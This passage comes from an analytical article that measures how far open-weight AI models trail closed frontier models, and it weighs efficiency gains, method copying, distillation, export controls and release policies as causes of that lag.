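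Their figures are 8.5 months for the reasoning era and 4.8 for the current era of agentic tasks. If the lag also halved going into the reasoning era, it was about 17 months in the era before, which is roughly the time between OpenAI's release of GPT-3.5 Turbo to developers in March 2023 and the release of Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024. The last column shows each catch-up time divided by the average interval between leading closed releases in that era.

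| Era | First closed leader | Open-weight match | Catch-up time | Interval between closed releases | Catch-up time in intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early scaling | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1 405B | about 17 months | 213 days | 2.4 |
| Reasoning | o1-preview | DeepSeek-R1, May version | 8.5 months | 120 days | 2.2 |
| Agentic | Claude Opus 4.5 | Kimi K2.6 | 4.8 months | 51 days | 2.9 |
| Agentic, counted from GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | GLM-5.2 | 6 months | 51 days | 3.6 |

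Three eras give only two ratios between catch-up times, and both depend on which model is chosen to start each era. Cloutier and colleagues start the agentic era with Opus 4.5 because most experts regard it as the first reliable agent. GPT-5.2, released a few weeks later, did better on their own tests, and open-weight models took six months to match it. If the era started with GPT-5.2 instead, the catch-up time would have fallen by 30% rather than by half since the reasoning era.

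The lag for the reasoning era is similarly uncertain, because it drops to less than six months if the tested model was the full o1. With a six-month lag for GPT-5.2, that would mean no improvement between the last two eras. The lag for the first era is also uncertain, since counting from the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 would lengthen it to about 20 months.

Omitting an open-weight model could also change the result. Cloutier and colleagues picked the models they considered the best of their time. If one they left out, such as Llama 3 70B, had already beaten GPT-3.5 Turbo in April 2024, the first era would be three months shorter.

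It may also have become easier to catch up on the tests. Cloutier and colleagues don't believe that open-weight models had overtaken the closed frontier by July, even though K3 scored higher than Fable 5 on the agentic tests. They still prefer Fable for their daily work and point out that developers can build training tasks that closely resemble a public benchmark.

With all these changes, the lag still falls over the long run from well over a year to about half a year, but the claim that it halves with each era no longer holds. thezvi writes that the lag is fewer months than before, but "the months are denser now". OpenAI and Anthropic release models much more often, so the lag has not shrunk at all when measured in closed releases.

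### A forecast for 3 December 2026

In June 2026 Dborin, the founder of the AI company Doubleword, published a forecast for the day of Raschka's measurement. In *Prediction*, Dborin (2026) plotted the lag on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and found that it had been shrinking since the summer of 2024. A straight line through the points reached zero around 3 December 2026.

Dborin did not take the date seriously. He repeated the calculation on 18 separate benchmarks that Artificial Analysis runs, and the average lag stayed almost flat, at just under five months. Most of the improvement was in coding, where the lag had fallen from 15 months to one or two, while on most other tests the lag had grown moderately. He concluded that either prediction could be supported, depending on the measure chosen.

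On 3 December, open-weight models were 93 days behind on the Progress Index. The straight-line estimate was off by about three months, and the flat-average estimate by just under two. Ergo, the release closest to that date, came out two days earlier and was almost six months behind.

Dborin's forecast extrapolated an older scale than the Progress Index, and it came closer on that scale. Willison (2026) noted in October, in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, that K3.1 Pro scored 55 on version 4.3 of the Intelligence Index. One closed model, Opus 5.5, was still ahead at 58, while Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 53. Because K3.1 Pro was ahead of Fable 5.1 on this scale, its lag on 4 November would have been shorter than 64 days unless an older closed model had also reached 55.

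Four days after K3.1 Pro's announcement, Artificial Analysis introduced version 5 of its index, and the model's distance to the leader rose from 3 points to 12, though neither model had changed. Artificial Analysis had replaced or upgraded several tests and built most of the index on private data. K3's score had also dropped between versions. It was 57 on the version in use in July, but *Le modèle chinois Kimi K3.1 Pro rattrape peu à peu Claude Opus* (Le Fil IA, 2026) puts K3.1 Pro's 55 points 11 above K3, which implies that K3 scored only 44 on version 4.3. Scores from different versions therefore can't be used to show a trend, which is why Raschka used the Progress Index.

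The straight line was also a poor model of the lag. Its early points depend on scores for 2024 models, which yaroslavvb considers unreliable on this index. If those lags were overestimated, the line was too steep. A lag of zero also requires an open-weight model to beat every closed one, which is harder than trailing them by less. Extending the line past December would have given open-weight models a growing lead.

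### Closed models the public cannot use

All these estimates measure the lag from a closed model's public release. Developers finish their models earlier and sometimes give them to selected customers first. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and restricted it to trusted defenders. The public got a model of that class on 9 June, when Anthropic released Fable 5. Cloutier and colleagues assume that Mythos finished training in mid-February, 114 days before Fable 5's release.

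K3.1 Pro scored higher than Fable 5 on the Progress Index, so a downloadable model had reached Fable 5's level by 4 November. The length of the lag depends on the date it is measured from. The table is based on the assumption that Mythos Preview was at least as capable as Fable 5.

| Start of the wait | Date | Wait until 4 November |
|---|---|---|
| Public release of Fable 5 | 9 June | 148 days |
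| Announcement of Mythos Preview | 7 April | 211 days |
| End of training (assumed) | mid-February | about 262 days |

For defenders with access to Mythos Preview, the wait was almost seven months, two months longer than for everyone else. Restricting a model therefore gives the chosen defenders more preparation time than the published lag suggests. It also means that the published lag understates how far open-weight developers are behind their closed rivals:

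lag between finished models = published lag + time the closed developer holds its model − time the open-weight developer holds its own

Open-weight developers also hold their models before release, so adding all of Anthropic's 114 days to the lag would overstate it. Moonshot released K3's weights 11 days after launching the model and K3.1 Pro's 12 days after, and those delays exclude whatever time it spent preparing each launch. Developers rarely disclose how long they hold their models, so this correction is hard to calculate.

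Hidden models could also distort the trend. If Anthropic and OpenAI now test their models for longer before release, open-weight models would seem to be catching up faster even if they weren't. Cloutier and colleagues reply that the delay is not new. OpenAI held GPT-4 for 218 days before releasing it, almost twice the researchers' estimate for Mythos. If these two models are typical, including the delay would make the fall in the lag since 2023 steeper. But two models are too few to establish that, and the date for Mythos is a guess.

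When open-weight developers have not yet matched a closed model, the time since its announcement gives only a minimum for the lag. In July, thezvi judged that K3 was still clearly behind Mythos Preview, which was then just over three months old. The lag at that level was therefore at least three months and still growing. An estimate based only on publicly available models would have missed this gap.

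Chinese developers also keep some of their strongest models closed. Bloomberg reported in November that Alibaba had launched Qwen4-Max without releasing its weights and had claimed that it rivalled Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. If the claim is right, Chinese developers may be closer to the American frontier than K3.1 Pro suggests. A comparison between the two countries, like CAISI's in the spring, would then understate the open-weight lag if it included Qwen4-Max.

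## What drives the catching up

Open-weight developers have stayed within months of the closed frontier with far less computing power. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as two leading Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax, combined. Cheaper training, copied methods and distillation all help developers with less compute. Other causes affect only when weights are released or how well a model scores on tests. Any explanation also has to account for how the lag has changed. It was over a year after GPT-4, reached a low around January 2025, and has since shrunk or grown depending on the test.

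### Cheaper training

Developers keep finding architectures, data and training methods that reach the same ability with less compute, so a company that can't afford to train GPT-5 today can match it later at a lower cost. Ho and colleagues estimated how fast this happens by writing a model's capability as

C = k ln F + b

Here F is the training compute, k is the value of extra compute, and b is the quality of the methods. k was measured within three families of Meta models (LLaMA, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1), because the models in a family share a training recipe, and it averaged 0.168. Using this value, the estimated b rose by 0.297 a year among frontier models. The compute needed to reach a fixed level therefore falls each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

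The value of k differs across the three families, so the rate is very uncertain. Llama 2 alone gives a fourfold improvement a year, Llama 3.1 gives a twentyfold one, and the full range is 1 to 50.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, also attributes most of the growth in capabilities in recent years to algorithmic progress, and writes that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Ho and colleagues estimate that better methods would raise the frontier by 0.3 units a year even if compute stayed the same, just over half of the 0.55 units it actually gains.

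GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 show what a sixfold rate means for the lag. Epoch AI puts their training compute at 6.6 × 10^25 and 4.2 × 10^24 operations, a ratio of 15.7. A developer that improves its efficiency sixfold a year but never uses more compute would offset this in

ln 15.7 / ln 6 = 2.75 / 1.79 ≈ 1.5 years, or about 18 months

Open-weight developers took about half as long. Kimi K2.6 passed GPT-5's ECI score 8.4 months after GPT-5 came out, and DeepSeek V4 Pro was about as capable as GPT-5 after 8.5 months, according to CAISI. DeepSeek V3.2 scored 3.5 points lower than GPT-5.

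More than half of the difference disappears if the calculation allows for growth in DeepSeek's compute. Training V4 Pro took about 9.7 × 10^24 operations, which reduces the ratio to 6.8 and the expected wait to 13 months. Epoch AI labels its GPT-5 estimate speculative, and Kaplan says public estimates of the compute behind Claude models have typically been too high. If the GPT-5 estimate is twice the true figure, the original expected wait falls from 18 months to 14. Copied methods and distillation could account for the rest of the difference, or efficiency may improve faster than sixfold a year.

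The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, argues for a much faster rate in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). The paper fits a line through the models that reached each level of capability with less compute than any model before them. The table shows how long each rate would take to offset the 15.7-fold difference.

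| Estimate | Efficiency gain per year | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier study of pretraining, 2012–2023 | 3-fold | 30 months |
| Ho and colleagues, central estimate | 6-fold | 18 months |
| Ho and colleagues, most efficient models only | 9-fold | 15 months |
| MIRI, low | 16-fold | 12 months |
| MIRI, high | 60-fold | 8 months |

A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the same post objected that MIRI's result depends mainly on Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3, whose developers are widely thought to have used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Later models could easily be more efficient. The faster rate may still be the relevant one for the lag, because an open-weight developer only has to reach the same level, no matter how much compute the first developer used. But a line through the models that used the least compute also includes any reductions in compute from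 distillation, unless someone removes the distilled models, as Ho and colleagues did, so the faster rate may combine several causes of catching up.

### What a compute gap is worth in months

Epoch AI points out that efficiency gains that reach everyone leave the ratio of compute between closed and open-weight developers unchanged. These gains explain how open-weight developers can match an earlier level of closed-model performance. Estimating how far behind they should be when both sides keep improving requires a different calculation.

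GPT-5 scores 0.84 units higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the scale used by Ho and colleagues and 20 points higher on the ECI, so one unit equals about 24 points. Ten times the compute adds 0.168 × ln 10 ≈ 0.39 units, or about nine points. The closed frontier gains 14 points a year, so a developer with equally good methods and a tenth of the compute would be about eight months behind. The average gap in early 2026 was eight points, close to the predicted nine. Lambert also suggests that the logarithmic return on compute may be why open-weight models have stayed closer than many experts expected.

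The same calculation can be applied to individual pairs of models, using the scores from Epoch AI's May 2026 data.

| Closed model | Open-weight model | Compute ratio | Predicted gap | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Llama 2 70B (July 2023) | 26 | 13 points | 13 points |
| o1 | DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | about 10 | 9 points | 3 points |
| GPT-5 | Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking (July 2025) | 14 | 10 points | 4 points |
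| GPT-5 | gpt-oss-120b (August 2025) | 13 | 10 points | 9 points |
| GPT-5 | DeepSeek-V3.2 (December 2025) | 16 | 11 points | 4 points |

Compute alone explains the long lag of 2023 well. Llama 2 was as far behind GPT-4 as its smaller training run would suggest, and open-weight developers caught up when Meta used more compute than OpenAI had used. Compute also explains the gap between OpenAI's own closed and open-weight models of August 2025. The three Chinese models did about six or seven points better than predicted, which equals five or six months of progress at the recent rate. DeepSeek-V3.2 benefited from four more months of progress than GPT-5, but that explains only about two of its extra points.

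This calculation is rough because the figures for o1 and GPT-5 are speculative and compute is a poor predictor of some models' scores. By Epoch AI's estimates, xAI used over seven times as much compute for Grok 4 as OpenAI used for GPT-5, yet Grok 4 scored 2.6 points lower. Alibaba's closed Qwen3-Max used three times as much compute as the July version of Qwen3 and scored a point lower. Still, the pattern suggests that something besides compute has helped Chinese developers since R1, or at least has raised their scores.

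### Copying methods

When a closed developer announces a breakthrough, its rivals learn that the approach works, even if the details stay secret. They can then spend their limited compute on that approach instead of testing many others. Cloutier and colleagues describe the whole history of the lag as a cycle in which a closed developer jumps ahead with a new kind of model, then others work out and reproduce the main advances.

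Reasoning models are the clearest case of developers catching up without a published recipe. OpenAI named the method behind o1 but didn't disclose the details, and DeepSeek still published R1 130 days after o1 was announced. Epoch AI has heard that Anthropic reproduced the method within about two weeks of the announcement, though this is hearsay.

Epoch AI also gives an example from biology. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, won a prediction contest before its developers had published the full method. Within seven months, a small academic team that knew only the general design had built RoseTTAFold. It scored 80% on a measure of accuracy, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2, and Epoch AI estimates that it used about half as much compute as AlphaFold 2.

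Copying takes time even when the method is known. A training run might last three months, while the leader keeps improving. Developers also still have to find out which details matter. According to Epoch AI, MiniMax and Z.ai use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs, so they evidently can't copy everything they need.

Open publication helps followers learn from one another. Alibaba trained Qwen3 with DeepSeek's GRPO method, and Lambert thinks this deliberate sharing gives Chinese companies an advantage over Silicon Valley, where secrets spread mostly through private conversations. AI Proem's *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs* reports a stronger claim from people in the field, who say DeepSeek supplies a base model near the frontier and the other companies close the remaining gap with further training.

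That claim can't be literally true of the main Qwen, Kimi and GLM models of 2025. Their parameter counts all differ from DeepSeek-V3's, so they can't be its weights with extra training. Their developers could still have adopted its design and methods, which DeepSeek described in detail.

Epoch AI doubts that copying makes up for a tenfold difference in compute, because closed developers can read the same papers. Open developers reveal more about their models than they learn about closed ones, since OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish comparable descriptions. But copying can help followers more just after a closed developer makes a large advance, because they then have more to gain from copying the leader than the leader has from copying them.

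Copying fits the low in the lag around January 2025. Reinforcement learning was new, its first gains were large, and DeepSeek added it to V3 for only about 5% of V3's stated training cost. The advance behind GPT-4 had depended much more on scale, so developers who knew that it worked still needed a huge training run to match it. Copying explains the period since R1 less well. Closed developers have had time to put more compute into reinforcement learning, and no later method has given followers such a large gain for so little money.

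Open-weight developers also invent their own methods. According to thezvi, Moonshot says that changes to the architecture, data and training of Kimi K3 made it about 2.5 times as efficient as K2, released a year earlier. A shortage of compute gives developers a reason to look for such savings, but finding them also takes compute, because researchers have to test whether an idea still works at a larger scale. Closed developers can run more of these tests and pay researchers more. Epoch AI puts a junior researcher's salary at about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic and between $100,000 and $200,000 at DeepSeek. Epoch AI sees no reason to expect the companies with less compute to innovate faster.

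### Distillation

Distillation is the most disputed cause. Alibaba used token probabilities to distil its own Qwen3 models, but closed developers don't reveal these probabilities for their models, so a rival usually trains on a closed model's written answers instead.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of them, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000, according to *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* in Lambert's newsletter, Interconnects. OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions to collect outputs systematically, according to Just Security, a law and policy journal.

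In July Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable 5 to build Kimi K3. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied sarcastically that the company must have trained a new frontier model in 15 days. Outside experts objected that US officials had not supported their claims. DeepSeek had earlier denied copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models to train R1.

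Xian counted from 1 July, but Anthropic first released Fable 5 on 9 June, 37 days before K3. That is still too short to pretrain a 2.8-trillion-parameter model, though it might have allowed some late training on Fable's answers. The reply also doesn't address the use of older Claude models, which Anthropic had complained about in February. Fable was probably the main source of K3's distilled data, according to thezvi, but Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, thinks it probably had no effect on K3.

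The alleged volume was large enough to matter for Moonshot and MiniMax, which Interconnects estimates collected 150 to 400 billion tokens. Olmo 3, an open model from the institute where Lambert works, needed only 20 billion for the stage of training in which such data is most useful. Interconnects considers DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges too few to have meaningfully affected its next model.

Nobody has measured how many months distillation takes off the lag, and Interconnects doubts that measuring it would be easy. Epoch AI looked for indirect evidence. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, the smaller model solved 72.6% of AIME problems to R1's 79.8%, and 62.1% of GPQA Diamond questions to R1's 71.5%. Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens, but distillation was only one part of its recipe.

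Epoch AI guesses from such cases that distillation can reduce the compute needed for broad ability several-fold, though probably not tenfold. On the scale used above, a threefold reduction corresponds to about 4.4 ECI points, or just under four months of progress at the closed frontier. That would account for much of the unexplained advantage of the Chinese models. This calculation is illustrative and assumes that the reduction applies to all skills, but distillation works much better for some than others.

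Lambert's statements show that the role of distillation is unsettled. On 17 February 2026 he wrote that constant distillation probably accounted for a large part of the catching up, but that it seemed less relevant as reinforcement learning grew. A week later, after Anthropic's accusation, Interconnects said distillation was not a crucial factor in the Chinese companies' later-stage training.

The technical argument that distillation has a small effect is that distilled data mostly provides worked examples to prepare a model for reinforcement learning. The model then has to learn from its own attempts, which another company's model can't generate for it, and generating them takes most of the compute. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by a developer at the AI company Zyphra, likewise attributes the largest gains to reinforcement learning and says that companies distil mainly because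 it is much cheaper than paying people to write examples. Lambert adds that the strongest model is often not the best teacher, so a company may not need access to the latest closed model.

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations sees a larger effect. He says distillation saves DeepSeek hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars in research costs. He and Lambert could both be right. If DeepSeek could have bought or generated similar data elsewhere, distillation would have saved it money without shortening the lag by much. If it had no other source, or spent the savings on more training, distillation would have shortened the lag more.

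Some of the disagreement is about whether distilled models are as good as they look. The White House wrote in an April memorandum that they only "appear to perform comparably on select benchmarks". Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replies that this is no longer consistently true and cites GLM-5.1's hacking ability as a counterexample.

Hacking also offers a partial test of how much open-weight models depend on answers from closed ones. The Decoder suggests that K3 was weak at building exploits because Anthropic blocks answers about them. But a month later, GLM-5.3 almost matched Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had never offered to the public. Blocking the answers may have delayed open-weight models, but their developers found other ways to teach the skill, such as the security tasks that Moonshot removed from K3.1 Pro's training.

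Distillation may help explain why the lag has stayed short, but the spread of a new method better explains why it reached its low in January 2025. R1-Zero, which was trained without any examples of reasoning, came within two points of R1 in competition mathematics. Copied chains of thought were therefore unnecessary for most of that ability, although text from closed models could have entered the pretraining data.

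### Chips, money and competition

US export controls prevent Chinese companies from legally buying Nvidia's best chips. DeepSeek admitted that it lacked the chips to offer V4 Pro to most customers, according to McGuire, and Moonshot paused new subscriptions when demand for K3 exceeded its capacity. Tang Jie, the head of Z.ai, has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening.

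Some chips may be getting past the export controls. US officials say that DeepSeek trained V4 on smuggled Nvidia Blackwell chips, and the V4 report doesn't name the chips used. Stan (2026), in *White House*, reports that K3 faced a similar accusation, which Nvidia's chief executive disputed. Confirming the accusations would not change the estimates of training compute above, which for models such as V4 Pro come from the numbers of parameters and tokens. But the more Chinese developers rely on smuggled chips, the more compute they could lose if enforcement improved.

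McGuire believes closing the loopholes could extend the American lead from months to years. Chip limits alone would have to be extreme to do this. At 14 ECI points a year, a two-year lead is 28 points, and if both sides had equally good methods, the leader would need about a thousand times as much compute to hold it. But fewer chips also mean fewer experiments, so Chinese developers would find and copy methods more slowly. McGuire would also restrict access to American models and chipmaking tools.

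The lag stays shorter when several companies are competing to publish the next record open-weight model. Between January and April 2026, Moonshot and Z.ai replaced the best open-weight model on the ECI three times. Lambert notes that users concentrate on the few most successful open models, which leaves little reward for coming third. Investors add to the pressure. Soon after K3's launch, Bloomberg reported that Moonshot planned to list its shares in Hong Kong within six months.

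In 2023 and early 2024, the field had to wait for Meta to release an open-weight model that matched GPT-4. Competition has been intense since DeepSeek released R1, but the lag has not clearly fallen. Competition probably does more to stop the lag from growing than to shorten it.

### Why companies publish their weights

The open-weight lag depends on whether developers choose to release their models' weights, as well as on how capable the models they can build are. In July 2024, Mark Zuckerberg argued that open models protect privacy, become safer when many people examine them, and let outside developers improve Meta's technology. Meta has since moved away from releasing its leading models openly.

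Chinese companies have additional reasons to publish their weights. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI, thinks they do it partly out of ideology and partly because they are behind, since few customers would pay for a Chinese model below the frontier. He also points to China's lack of compute for serving customers, as thezvi reports. Publishing the weights lets other companies run the model on their own chips, so on this view American export controls have unintentionally encouraged open release. Ball's employer competes with these models, but his explanation fits the compute shortages at DeepSeek and Moonshot.

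Companies also copy one another's release policies. Epoch AI notes that Baidu, which had been committed to closed models, published the weights of ERNIE 4.5 and cited DeepSeek as a reason. Alibaba has published most of its models since mid-2024 but kept its best ones closed. In July thezvi thought Alibaba had given up on closed models because they were too weak to compete, but the company launched Qwen4-Max in November without publishing the weights.

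If companies publish model weights mainly because they are behind and short of chips, their reasons for doing so will weaken as they catch up. A Chinese developer with a model at the frontier and enough chips to serve it could earn more by selling access. The open-weight lag could then grow even as Chinese companies closed the gap with American ones.

### Testing time and training for benchmarks

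Safety testing also shortens the published lag by delaying the release of closed models. Open-weight developers appear to spend less time on such testing. According to thezvi, DeepSeek released R1 as soon as it was usable and left known faults to be fixed in the May version, which made the company look closer to the frontier than it was. Moonshot did not submit K3 to a voluntary 30-day White House review. A closed developer that waits for such a review gives its rivals up to a month to catch up.

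Testing time doesn't explain why the lag fell after 2023, since OpenAI held GPT-4 for longer than Cloutier and colleagues assume Anthropic held Mythos.

Training towards public benchmarks may account for part of the six or seven points by which the Chinese models beat the compute prediction. But the lag was shortest around January 2025 on both public and private tests, so benchmark training can't be the main reason it was so short then.

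### If developers stopped publishing or closed firms restricted access

If every open-weight developer stopped publishing, the lag would start to grow by a day every day. Followers and closed developers could no longer learn methods from new open weights and papers. But the models already published would remain available, and people with enough compute could improve them a lot by further training, as Z.ai did to make GLM-5.3 and Moonshot did to make K3.1 Pro.

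Efficiency gains would also continue. If they cut the compute needed sixfold each year, training a model like DeepSeek-V3.2 would go from 4.2 × 10^24 operations to 7 × 10^23 within a year, less than Meta used for Llama 2 70B in 2023. More organisations could then afford to train such a model, and only one of them would have to release the weights. If only the Chinese companies stopped releasing weights, Amazon or another American developer could still release new ones.

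Restrictions by closed firms would mainly affect distillation. Rivals could no longer collect answers from the newest models, but they would keep the data they already had and could use open-weight models as teachers. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* describes a Western model, Inkling, whose developer used Moonshot's Kimi as a teacher. Sequoia says this was legal, whereas the terms of GPT and Claude prohibit using their outputs in the same way.

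Restricting access would not hide that a new method works if companies still announced their results. OpenAI hid o1's chains of thought from the start, and R1 still followed within months. A developer could also keep its models secret, but it would lose the income from selling them. Interconnects expects no leading company to stop offering API access to its models soon. If one did restrict its best model for longer, open-weight developers would probably fall further behind that model, but the published lag could shrink because it counts only public releases.
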